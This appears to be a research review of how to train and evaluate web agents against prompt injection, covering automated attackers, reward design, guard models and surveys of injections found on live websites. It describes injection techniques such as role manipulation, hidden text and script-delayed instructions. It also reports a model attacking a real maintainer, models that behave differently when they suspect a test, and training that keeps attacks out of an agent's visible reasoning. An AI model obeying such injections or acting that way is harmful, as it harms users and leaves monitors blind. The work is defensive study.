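Google also employs specialist teams to attack Gemini in its Workspace products and catalogues new attacks from inside and outside the company. There is less public detail about its newest models. Future AGI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems, writes that Gemini 4 Argon has adversarial training and real-time security checks. This second-hand account is not enough to estimate how well Argon resists injections.

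### The cost of an attacker

Finding an attack on Gemini can cost less than $10, according to Google DeepMind's researchers. AutoInject makes up to 260 attempts for each combination of user task and attacker's goal. GCG, an older method, tests 512 variations at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of about 20 tokens.

Training a strong general attacker takes far more computing power. OpenAI used about as much on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models, and calls it the largest documented safety training run. Most developers don't have the computing budget for that. ARLAS and PISmith show that much smaller attackers can find useful attacks on small models, but not whether training on those attacks would improve a leading model.

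The cost of training an attacker is easier to justify if the attacker can be reused. OpenAI tested GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 that had not been trained to attack on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, in a set-up that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A developer with a small budget could therefore use a prompted model until its attacks stop working, and pay for a trained attacker only then.

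## What should the agent be rewarded for doing when it meets an injection?

The developer has to decide which response to an injection earns the reward. An agent that leaves the tea towel out of the basket can still finish the comparison without comment, finish it and warn the user, ask what to do, or stop.

### Four ways to leave the tea towel alone

| Response | What the user gets | What the agent learns | Main cost |
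|---|---|---|---|
| Finish without comment | "Kettle A" | A stranger's request is not part of the task | The user never hears of the attack |
| Finish and warn | "Kettle A", and a note about the review | To recognise attacks as well as resist them | False warnings on harmless pages |
| Ask | A question about the tea towel | To leave doubtful requests to the user | Interruptions, and the user may say yes |
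| Stop | No recommendation | A suspicious page is unusable | Any reviewer can block the shopping |

Finishing the task without comment is the easiest response to score, because the correct result is the same as on the control page. A warning is more useful when the attack is serious, such as an email that tries to get the agent to forward the user's bank statements. But a warning that repeats the attacker's words or link can pass the attack on to the user, and people soon ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

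The agent has little reason to ask the user about the tea towel, since the user wanted a comparison, not a purchase. Asking makes more sense when an instruction may be genuine and a mistake would be serious, such as a notice that the kettle needs an adaptor sold separately. But an agent working overnight has nobody to ask. The agent should stop when it can't separate the task from the attack, for example if a page demands card details before it shows a price.

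For most pages, then, finishing is the best default, with a short warning if the attacker wanted something harmful.

Rewarding the agent only for recognising attacks would be a mistake. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) tested 15 models twice on the same attacked pages, once as detectors and once as agents with a user's task to do. When a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the detection test 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%.

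### Turning a response into a training signal

An agent trained on demonstrations learns to copy whatever the transcripts contain, including any comments. If the transcripts for attacked pages end with a warning, the training set also needs transcripts for control pages that end without one.

What a preference pair teaches depends on the rejected answer as well as the preferred one. Preferring a finished comparison to a tea-towel purchase teaches the agent to resist the injection, but does little to discourage it from abandoning the task. That requires another pair, in which the preferred transcript finishes the task and the rejected one gives up. On the control page, a pair can prefer a plain answer to one that falsely warns of an injection.

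Rewards have to cover completing the task as well as resisting the injection. ARLAS, the self-play method described earlier, gives +1 for a completed task and −1 for either leaking information or failing the task without a leak. This discourages refusal, but it also penalizes stopping as much as leaking a password.

Suppose an agent that carries on will resist and finish with probability p, and will otherwise obey the attacker. Finishing earns 1, obeying earns −c and stopping earns s. Carrying on has the higher expected reward when:

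- p − c(1 − p) > s, or equivalently p > (s + c) ÷ (1 + c)

With ARLAS's values (s = −1 and c = 1), the threshold is zero, so the agent should carry on even when it will almost certainly leak the password. If the reward for stopping is 0, the threshold rises to 0.5. If the penalty for obeying the injection is also raised to 3, the threshold rises to 0.75. A developer could reasonably use the low threshold for an agent buying tea towels and the high one for an agent with access to bank accounts.

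None of these values depends on whether the agent warns the user when it finishes, because the basket is the same either way. To train the agent to warn, the developer also has to score its final message and penalise warnings on control pages. Training the agent to ask also requires a simulated user who answers.

### Copying the agent's behaviour on the clean page

Consistency training does not require the developer to write a correct answer. The model first responds to a clean input, and the developer then trains it to behave the same way when the input also contains an attack. For a web agent, the clean input would be the control page.

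Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two versions of this method on five reasoning models. One version, BCT, trains the model to reproduce its entire clean response, including its reasoning. The other, ACT, matches the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It does so only at the tokens just before the response begins, which are identical in both inputs:

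- loss = the sum over layers ℓ and shared positions t of ‖h(attacked)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t]‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original. Usually only about six positions are shared, so the number of activations to match doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

Each model was trained on 500 examples with injections and 500 ordinary ones. The tests were single requests with an injection in the accompanying data, not web tasks. On three of the five models, both versions reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to nearly zero. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT against fixed attacks, which on one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. But ACT did better against an attacker trained separately against each version, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.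 On Gemma-4-E4B, neither version was an effective defense against such an attacker.

Consistency training would teach a web agent to finish the task without mentioning the injection, because its answer on the control page contains no warning. It would also preserve the agent's mistakes. If the agent picks the leaking kettle on the control page, it will learn to pick it on the attacked page too. Sometimes the right action differs between the two pages. If the injection is in a pop-up that covers the reviews, the agent has to close the pop-up before it can do what it did on the control page.

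### DMAST and reasoning that leaves out the attack

In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST), Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined demonstrations, clean-page actions and rewards to train one web agent. The agent receives each page as both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. The attacker writes HTML and styling that a program inserts into the live page, so the injection appears in both. As in ARLAS, the attacker tries to make the agent reveal invented personal details, and the rewards are the same.

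In a preliminary test, an untrained agent, Gemma 3 27B, leaked details more often when the injection appeared in the screenshot. It leaked them in 24.1% of runs when the injection was only in the accessibility tree, 34.4% when it was only in the screenshot, and 35.7% when it was in both. Each condition had 1,000 runs.

DMAST trains a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The 27B model plays agent and attacker in 4,000 runs, and plays the agent alone in 4,000 more. The small model learns from the successful runs, which provide 4,315 steps by the agent and 2,963 by the attacker.
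2. **Reasoning about the task.** The 27B model completes tasks on clean pages. The attacker then adds an injection at each step, but the correct action stays the same. A language model that knows this action and can see both versions of the page writes three to five sentences of reasoning that lead to it. The reasoning names the goal and the page elements the agent needs, and must not mention the attack or anything suspicious. The small model trains on the attacked pages with this reasoning, mixed with clean runs.
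3. **Self-play.** The small model plays both roles in ten rounds of reinforcement learning, with 48 tasks per round and 16 attempts at each. The newest attacker appears in at least half of the groups of attempts, and earlier ones appear in the rest.

On the kettle page, reasoning from the second stage would mention the price limit, the two wattages and the complaint about the lid, then move to the answer. The idea is that an agent thinking only about its task has nothing to distract it.

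This approach teaches the agent never to mention an attack, so neither the user nor a monitor that reads its reasoning will find out about one. The reasoning also comes from a model that already has the correct action, so it shows the right choice but not how to tell a genuine button from a planted one.

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on 28 unseen tasks from MiniWob++, a collection of small web exercises such as choosing a date, and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, which has more realistic websites. An untrained 27B model wrote the attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of runs with a leak, and attacked completion is the percentage in which the agent finished the task without a leak.

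| Agent | MiniWob++, ASR | MiniWob++, completion | VisualWebArena, ASR | VisualWebArena, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9 | 14.0 | 41.2 | 6.2 |
| After imitation | 16.8 | 19.5 | 36.4 | 5.1 |
| After reasoning stage | 15.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 8.2 |
| After self-play (full DMAST) | 10.8 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Untrained, with security prompt | 7.4 | 15.3 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Full DMAST, with security prompt | 4.5 | 25.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

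DMAST beat the three other training methods in the comparison, the best of which had attack success rates of 14.4% on MiniWob++ and 30.9% on VisualWebArena. Self-play accounts for most of the added resistance. On VisualWebArena, the reasoning stage left the attack success rate unchanged, and self-play then lowered it by 15 points.

Reasoning without mentioning the attack probably isn't what makes the agent resistant. When Liu and colleagues skipped the stage that trains this reasoning and went straight from imitation to self-play, the agent's attack success rate on MiniWob++ was 11.2%, compared with 10.8% for the full method, and its completion rate was 23.8%, compared with 25.7%. The 0.4-point gap in attack success is well within the standard error of about 1 point. The 1.9-point gap in completion is slightly larger than the standard errors of about 1.5 points, but could still be due to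 chance.

The large fall in leaks on VisualWebArena is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in completion might be, because it amounts to about four tasks in 100. The trained agent still failed nine tasks in ten under attack, which limits how much developers can learn from it about stronger agents.

On its own, the security prompt prevented more leaks than all three stages of DMAST training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "refusal collapse", in which the agent avoids acting at all. Their evidence is that completion on VisualWebArena fell from about six tasks to three, but a drop that small could be chance, and completion on MiniWob++ rose slightly. Combining the prompt with the training worked best, with few leaks and most of the gain in completion. Since the prompt takes little effort to add, a developer should try it before training the agent and then measure what the training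 adds.

### What the model learns instead

A model may get the right answers in training for the wrong reason, which is known as shortcut learning. If all the attacked pages are shops and all the harmless ones are news articles, a guard model can score perfectly by flagging shops. Similarly, if every notice added to an agent's training pages is hostile, the agent can succeed by ignoring all notices, and will then miss a real one announcing that kettle A has been recalled.

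The choice of harmless examples determines which shortcuts remain:

| Harmless examples | Shortcut that still works |
|---|---|
| Unrelated pages | Topic, layout or writing style |
| Control pages | Any added text |
| Control pages, and pages with a harmless notice in the same place | A difference in how the two kinds of notice are written |

Inserting harmless banners like those of Cao and colleagues through the same channels as the attacks removes the shortcut that control pages leave open. For an agent, some of these banners should change the correct answer. If a banner carries a recall notice for kettle A, an agent that ignores it recommends the wrong product and loses its reward.

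*BrowseSafe++* has control pages, but a guard may still be able to rely on a shortcut. In 24.4% of its pairs, the injection shares no language with the page around it, most often because the injection is in English and the page isn't. A guard could catch many of these by flagging the change of language. Adding harmless English notices to foreign-language pages would make this shortcut less reliable.

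### Comparing each attacked page with its control

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, two small guard models with 0.8 billion parameters each. One reads the three text views and the other reads screenshots. The guard gives each page x a score f(x), which should be high for attacks and low for harmless pages.

The loss has two parts. One penalises the guard for misclassifying either page on its own. The other, the pairwise part, penalises it unless the attacked page x⁺ scores higher than its control x⁻ by a comfortable margin m:

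- L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. For a score f, it equals ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ) if the page is attacked and ln(1 + eᶠ) if it is harmless. The softplus of z is ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows steadily when z is positive. The weight λ sets how much the comparison counts. For text, λ is 0.75 and m is 0.5.

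Say the guard gives the attacked kettle page a score of 2 and the control page a score of 1, perhaps because both are full of "buy now" buttons:

- Classification: ½(0.127 + 1.313) = 0.720
- Comparison: 0.75 × softplus(0.5 − 2 + 1) = 0.75 × 0.474 = 0.356
- Total: 1.08

The "buy now" buttons raise both scores equally, so they don't reduce the pairwise part of the loss. Only the injection can reduce it, because it is the only difference between the pages. If training lowers the control's score to −1, the total loss falls to 0.28.

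In use, the guard receives a single page, with no control to compare it with. The text guard divides the page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score, so it can catch an injection anywhere on the page. But a long harmless page has more windows, and so more chances to set off a false alarm.

The comparison models below are large general-purpose models that were instructed how to detect injections but not specially trained to do it. Each cell shows the F1 score out of 100, followed by the false-positive rate.

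| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3; 1.4% | 93.3; 7.4% | 93.0; 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6; 14.3% | 91.3; 15.1% | 91.6; 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3; 21.0% | 89.0; 21.2% | 89.7; 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2; 25.3% | 89.5; 21.0% | 87.4; 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5; 4.0% | 84.9; 3.8% | 84.4; 4.8% |

The small guard has the best F1 score in every view. On screenshots it scored 93.3 with a false-positive rate of 6.1%, while the best of four prompted models scored 78.7 with a false-positive rate of 28.1%. The text guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models.

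The guard had the advantage of training on 29,500 pairs from the same dataset, so the comparison shows that specialised training helps on familiar kinds of page. It doesn't show how much the pairwise part helps. Measuring that would require training the same guard without it.

The guard's 7.4% false-positive rate on Markdown is also too high for long browsing sessions. If errors are independent, the guard would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of sessions with 20 harmless pages. A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate to 0.88% and the share of sessions with a false alarm to 16%, but it also lowers the F1 score to 90.6.

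### Pages with no obvious label

These scores depend on every page having a correct label, but some pages are hard to classify. Three models voted twice each on whether the original pages contained an injection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept a page if at least four of the six votes were yes and discarded the rest. The discarded pages weren't used as harmless examples either, because each control is a copy of an attacked page. The guard is therefore trained on few borderline cases.

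The control pages also show that a model's verdict can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The pipeline kept only the control pages that Claude Sonnet 5 judged harmless in all four views. When Sonnet 5 later served as a detector, with different instructions, it flagged 21% to 28% of them.

Sellers' persuasive text can be hard to label. "The only kettle worth buying" is advertising, even if it sways an agent, while a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend the kettle whatever the user asked for is an injection. Pages that praise the product in a format designed for AI assistants fall between the two. A workable rule is to label text as an attack if it directs the agent to do something other than serve the user's request, and as harmless if it only makes a claim about the product, even a false one. An agent should still learn to doubt such claims, but that is a separate skill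 and needs its own tasks.

A site's real instructions can look just like an attack. "Add a delivery slot to your basket before checkout" is helpful if the user is buying a kettle and irrelevant if the user only wants to compare kettles. The detectors in *BrowseSafe++* receive the page without the user's task, so they can't tell which case applies. An agent knows the task, and its training data should include tasks that it can complete only by following the site's instructions.

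An attack can fail even when the agent tries to obey it. Suppose a planted review tells the agent to add tea towels to the basket, but the shop has sold out. An agent that tries to obey leaves the basket empty, and a check that looks only at the basket rewards it as if it had resisted. A builder can prevent this by checking the agent's actions for attempts to carry out the attack.

An attack can also seem to succeed by accident. An agent that clicks the wrong button may buy a tea towel even on the control page. If this happens in 2% of control runs and the attack success rate is 12%, the injection accounts for only about 10 of those 12 percentage points. Repeating each run several times makes it easier to tell resistance from luck before the run becomes a training example.

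### Checking the basket or asking a judge

According to Damianakis and Psounis, most agent benchmarks use a program to check whether an attack succeeded, based on either the final state of the environment or the agent's tool calls. Some add a model judge for criteria that a program can't check.

Checking the final state takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same state, and an attacker can't change that result through persuasion. But the check misses anything the agent undoes. An agent that puts the tea towel in the basket and later removes it has still obeyed the attacker, and only the record of its actions would show this.

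A state check also misses attacks on the agent's answer. A rival seller may only want the agent to recommend kettle B, and a recommendation leaves the basket empty. In a test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, an adaptive attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded on 40.6% of tasks where it aimed to change the answer and 7.9% of tasks where it aimed to change the state of an application. By these figures, a check of the state alone would have missed roughly nine in ten of the successful attacks.

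Their checker avoids this by setting the conditions for success before each test. It then examines the agent's final answer, the changes to the environment, or both. For the kettle task, the conditions could be that the answer names kettle A, that the basket is empty, and that the agent never tried to add anything to it. A program can check all three.

A judge is still needed to decide whether a warning was clear, or whether a summary has picked up the attacker's slant. It can make mistakes, and text from the attacked page can mislead it, as happened in *AdvSim2Real*. It is safest to let programs decide everything they can and to keep the judge's share of the reward small. People should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts, especially on the runs that earned the highest rewards.

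### When the user pastes the review

The agent can still learn too narrow a lesson even if the rewards are right. Suppose the user copies the kettle reviews into the chat and asks which kettle to buy. The tea-towel request is now in the user's own message rather than in a page the agent opened.

Damianakis and Psounis report from Claude Opus 5.5's system card that training to recognise injections in tool results had made early snapshots of the model (versions saved during training) more likely to obey injections in pasted text.

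The released model seems to have kept some of this weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists obeying instructions in pasted text among the problems developers may notice, and advises them to mark such text.

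A likely explanation is that the agent learned another shortcut. If every injection in training arrives in a tool result, the agent can earn full reward by distrusting tool results and trusting everything in the user's message. Control pages don't prevent this, because they arrive through the same tool.

The obvious remedy is to plant some injections in pasted text, but the harmless examples then need more care than they do for web pages. People often paste instructions they want the agent to follow, such as a recipe to convert into a shopping list or a colleague's list of corrections. The training set needs many such examples, with a reward for following the instructions, or the agent will learn to ignore part of what its user asks.

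## How do planted injections and synthetic pages differ from the live web?

The live web differs from synthetic training pages in three ways. Real people write the attacks for their own reasons, the surrounding pages are longer and messier, and the agent may be logged in to its user's account with a real payment card. Any of these differences could weaken the resistance the agent learned in training, but researchers have studied the attacks in much more detail than the pages or the agent's situation.

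### A million suspicious pages

Most of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* come from live websites, which makes it the best available record of what real attacks look like. Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. They took about 603,000 pages that the agent's injection classifier had flagged, added up to 3,000 a day that matched any of 25 text cues, and filtered the result in stages:

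| Stage | Left afterwards |
|---|---|
| Collect candidate pages | 1,152,315 |
| Remove duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Keep pages with at least four of six model votes for an injection | 58,036 |
| Rewrite each page to remove real names and prose | 48,092 |
| Check all four page views of the attacked page and its control | 33,561 |
| Check text, HTML, privacy and dates | 32,187 |

About 2.8% of the candidates survived, and the vote removed most of the others. Roughly nine in ten pages flagged by the classifier failed the vote, even assuming it had flagged every page that passed. Live websites evidently contain a lot of text that a classifier can mistake for an attack. These figures don't show how common injections are among all the pages the agent read, because the collection started with suspicious ones.

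The researchers then added 6,488 pairs with synthetic injections from the original *BrowseSafe*. They counted frequencies across all 38,675 pairs, so about one in six of the injections below is synthetic.

### Blunt orders, mostly in English

| Property | Most common values |
|---|---|
| Placement | Paragraph 28.7%, user's post or comment 25.8%, shared document 21.8%, email or message 9.4% |
| Technique | Role manipulation 25.0%, multi-stage chain 22.2%, tool-availability lure 13.4%, order to ignore earlier instructions 10.8% |
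| Style | Explicit 95.9%, indirect 3.1%, stealth 1.0% |
| Goal | Unauthorised action 43.2%, disrupting the task 33.6%, stealing data 17.8% |
| Language of the injection | English 89.1%, Spanish 3.8%, French 1.9% |

Role manipulation gives the agent a new identity, a multi-stage chain gives it a series of steps, and a tool-availability lure points it to tools it could use.

The older, synthetic *BrowseSafe* differs considerably. In its test set, 43% of the attacks were in hidden places such as HTML comments and form fields, compared with about 8% in *BrowseSafe++*, and nearly all tried to send data to the attacker. The synthetic set seems to have been designed around stealthier data theft than was later found.

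Some techniques that interest researchers hardly appear in this sample. Only 17 pairs hide the request in an encoding, although PIAtlas, the taxonomy described earlier, lists eight obfuscation techniques. A training set that covers every technique equally will therefore contain far more encoded attacks than the sample does. That may still be sensible, since attackers can change technique.

Marketplaces and checkout pages together supplied only 3.6% of the production pairs, while news sites and blogs supplied 36%. An agent trained only on shop pages has had no practice on the kinds of site where most of these injections appeared.

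In 24.4% of all pairs, the page and the injection share no language, mostly because the injection is in English and the page isn't. The dataset has 840 pages but only 85 injections in Japanese, and 365 pages but only 18 injections in Hindi. A language model asked to write an injection that fits a Japanese shop would probably write it in Japanese. Many real attackers don't match the page's language, so a realistic training set needs both injections that match and injections that don't.

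### New combinations, or just more collecting?

The dataset has 24 techniques, 18 placements and 6 goals, which makes 2,592 possible combinations. By September 2026, the production data contained 614 of them, or 24%. This figure is based on 30,552 distinct injections with consistent labels, each counted once at its earliest date.

| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | Total so far |
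|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 202 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 481 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 523 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 595 |
| July–21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 614 |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise from 481 to 614 as attacks becoming more diverse. They rule out more intensive collecting as the cause because the number of injections per quarter did not rise steadily. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a running total of combinations keeps rising for as long as anyone keeps collecting, even if attackers never change. If a combination made up one in 20,000 injections throughout, it would have a 47% chance of being absent from the 15,073 injections of 2025, and could then look new if it turned up in 2026.

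The changing mix of techniques is better evidence that attackers' habits are shifting. Role manipulation grew from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, although changes in what users browse could also have contributed to the increase.

A builder who copied the production data at the end of 2025 would have missed 133 combinations, more than a fifth of those known nine months later. Sampling all 2,592 combinations equally would put about three-quarters of the examples in combinations that nobody had yet found on a live page.

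### What the filters may have missed

The high share of explicit attacks may be due as much to the detection tools as to the attackers. An injection that reads like a routine delivery notice would probably match none of the text cues. The classifier would have to flag it, and then four of six models, which can also miss it, would have to vote that it was an injection. The true share of subtle attacks on the web could be much higher than 4%, but there is no way to tell from this dataset.

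Later stages of the pipeline also bias the data. Every injection must appear in all four page views, so the pipeline moves or drops any that are missing from the screenshot, which leaves fewer hidden attacks. The privacy check removes injections containing private information about third parties, so it could remove attacks aimed at a particular person or company.

The labeled attacks may also include false positives. People save prompts in shared documents for their own use, and a saved prompt that assigns a model a role can look just like role manipulation. The voting models were given the page without any information about why someone wrote it. Since role manipulation is the most common technique and shared documents are among the most common placements, some of the labeled attacks may be ordinary saved prompts.

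To protect privacy, a language model replaced names and brands and wrote new prose for nearly every passage of eight words or more, while keeping each page's structure, styling and layout. The injection stayed unchanged, so on many attacked pages it may be the only long passage that this model did not write. A guard model could learn to detect the change of author, a clue that live pages lack. The control pages don't remove this shortcut, because they contain only the rewritten text.

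### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The survey by Khodayari and colleagues, first released in April 2026, is the best source for estimating how common injections are. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped and checked the matches by a partly manual process.

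Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 sites, or about one page in 124,000. This rate is a minimum because the search could not find injections in unfamiliar wording, in most non-English text or inside images.

Training sets are usually about half attacks, but by this rough estimate only about eight in a million pages in the archive contain an injection. On a million such pages, a guard that caught every injection but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise eight correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The rate may well be higher in the inboxes and documents that agents read, but it would have to be more than 1,000 times higher before most of this guard's alarms were correct.

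Searches of two databases of internet-connected servers brought the collection to 15,387 injections. The attacks are repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. About 99% directly tell the model to abandon its current task, and 43% use language meant to override its safety rules. An injection can have several objectives, so these shares add up to more than 100%:

| Objective | Share of injections |
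|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 58% |
| Restrict use of personal or copyrighted material | 27% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 20% |
| Override with no clear purpose | 17% |
| Promote a product, site or person | 10% |
| Steal data | 0.1% |

Many people who write injections on the live web are site owners who want AI systems to leave their content alone. Synthetic training data is mostly designed around malicious attackers, where the right response is obvious. It is less clear that an agent should be rewarded for ignoring a site owner's request not to reuse someone's biography.

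The injections also last. Of the affected pages with archived copies from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. But the researchers started from pages that had one in October 2025, so they missed injections removed before then.

### Where the surveys disagree

Google also searched Common Crawl for common injection phrases, used a Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, notices to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes injections detected by the security company Palo Alto Networks, including 24 attempts on one page with a scam advertisement, all aimed at AI systems that approve ads.

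| Survey | Pages searched | Hidden from visitors | Most common aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Public archive and server databases | 87% | Disrupting the AI system |
| Google | Public archive | No figure | No figure |
| Unit 42 | Security company's detections | At most 62% | Irrelevant output (28.6%) |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Pages a browser agent read | About 8%, by placement | Unauthorised action (43.2%) |

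All four describe mostly crude attacks. Google found little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had already published, and replaying the *BrowseSafe++* injections unchanged rarely works, although revised versions do much better. But all three surveys that describe their search in detail relied at least partly on familiar phrases, so they could easily have missed the same attacks, those that avoid such phrases.

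The surveys differ on hidden text largely because they count different injections. Half of those found by Khodayari and colleagues are in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser never displays. Crawlers may read those headers, but a browser agent working from any of the four usual page views wouldn't receive them. *BrowseSafe++*, by contrast, favours injections that appear in a screenshot. Visible attacks therefore matter more for training a shopping agent, and hidden ones for training a crawler.

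A few sites can also dominate a count of pages. One template in the public survey accounts for 1,463 injections on two sites. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, so the two surveys based on it provide little evidence about email or private documents.

Some web text addressed to AI systems is harmless, and training sets need examples of it too. Google found site owners asking AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and Unit 42 opens its own article with a note telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational.

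### A three-dollar licence

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents a 2026 campaign against agents that write software. The attackers built a website that looked like documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms so it would rank higher in search results. They used off-screen text and data meant for search engines to tell the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The site accepted cards or cryptocurrency and displayed a fake licence key after a cryptocurrency payment.

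The researchers gave an agent browsing and payment tools, with no spending limit and no real money, and tested it with 26 language models. Four models paid: two from Meta's Llama family and two older Gemini models. The attackers' cryptocurrency address has received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requests, so there is no evidence that an agent outside the test has paid.

Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each advertising a similar website. One of those websites, built to make agents buy running shoes, had already appeared in Unit 42's March article.

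Most training pages are honest pages with one hostile passage, so removing the passage gives a harmless control page. Removing the hidden text from this site would still leave a scam that offers human visitors the same worthless licence. To resist it, an agent has to doubt the whole site, including the search result that led there. The injection also fits the task unusually well, because a programmer's agent may have a legitimate reason to buy a licence.

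### The parts of a page that generators leave out

A generated kettle shop has products, prices and reviews. A live shop may also have a consent banner covering the page, scripts that change the page after it loads, advertisements, badly nested code and recommendations based on the customer's last order. Very little research measures how these features affect resistance to injections.

| Often missing | How it could matter | Evidence |
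|---|---|---|
| Length | The task or the injection gets lost in the text | Models fail on long pages |
| Clutter | Harmless elements resemble attacks | Guards become less accurate |
| Scripts | An injection appears after the first check | Found in real attacks, effect unmeasured |
| Consent banner | The page gives a genuine order before the task starts | None found |
| Broken markup | Page views disagree about what is on the page | None found |
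| Personalised content | The attack sits among the user's own details | None found |

Page length is the most clearly measured difference. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, 0.7% of runs failed on plain text, 20.3% on HTML and 25.8% on the server's complete response, mainly because the input was too long. In *BrowseSafe++*, one detector could process only 88% of the HTML pages for the same reason. A model that fails before answering hasn't followed the injection, so long pages can make it look resistant. Neither result shows whether an agent that resists an injection on a short page would also resist it on a long one.

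The evidence on clutter comes from *BrowseSafe*, where harmless distractors made detectors less accurate. Nobody appears to have tested trained agents the same way.

Scripts can be part of the attack. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement that stores encoded instructions, then decodes them and adds them to the page after a delay, when an initial security scan may have finished. A saved copy without working scripts can't reproduce this. To practice handling this attack, an agent would need a page where the injection appears only after the agent first reads it.

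Consent banners are awkward because the agent has to respond to an instruction from the page before it can do what the user asked. An agent that never saw a banner in training might treat it as an attack and stop, or might click through anything that looks like a banner, including an attacker's imitation.

Even datasets based on real pages exclude some of the malformed HTML found on the live web. The final check in *BrowseSafe++* discards pages with mismatched HTML tags. A browser usually repairs such pages without showing an error, but software that converts them to Markdown may repair them differently, which could change what the agent receives.

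Personalised content is the hardest to reproduce, because privacy rules bar public datasets from including the details that make a page realistic. Sites can also send different pages to different visitors. When Khodayari and colleagues reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone. Some sites had probably removed them, and others may have shown an automated browser different content.

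### Logins, long sessions and real money

*BrowseSafe++* includes emails and shared documents, but each example is a single page with a single task. A real assistant might read forty messages and compare three calendars before it encounters an attack. The training methods described earlier use much shorter sessions, with at most five steps in ARLAS and twelve in *AdvSim2Real*'s form-filling tests.

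In long tasks, software often summarizes the earlier work so that the model can continue. The summary could include an injected instruction but omit the fact that a stranger wrote it. This weakness is plausible but has not been measured, and short training sessions would never expose it.

Some evidence from another field suggests that models act differently during a long task than when someone asks for their judgement. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. In simulated repeats, they edited the summary of the model's earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it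 still attacked when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models in that comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. The study did not involve web injections, but it is a reason not to rely on asking models short questions about whether a page is suspicious.

Access to real money changes both the consequences of a mistake and the defences. Zscaler removed the spending limit to find the worst case. An ordinary user's agent might have to ask before paying, which would stop some attacks whatever the model had learned.

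### Can the agent tell that the shop is fake?

An agent that recognises an artificial page might behave more carefully because it is being tested, which can make it look safer than it is. It might instead behave less carefully because nothing real is at stake, which can make it look more dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues treat awareness of a test and awareness of a simulation as separate problems.

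All the direct evidence comes from tests that did not use web pages. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and read their reasoning. Most of the models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra, however, said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the others in less than 10%.

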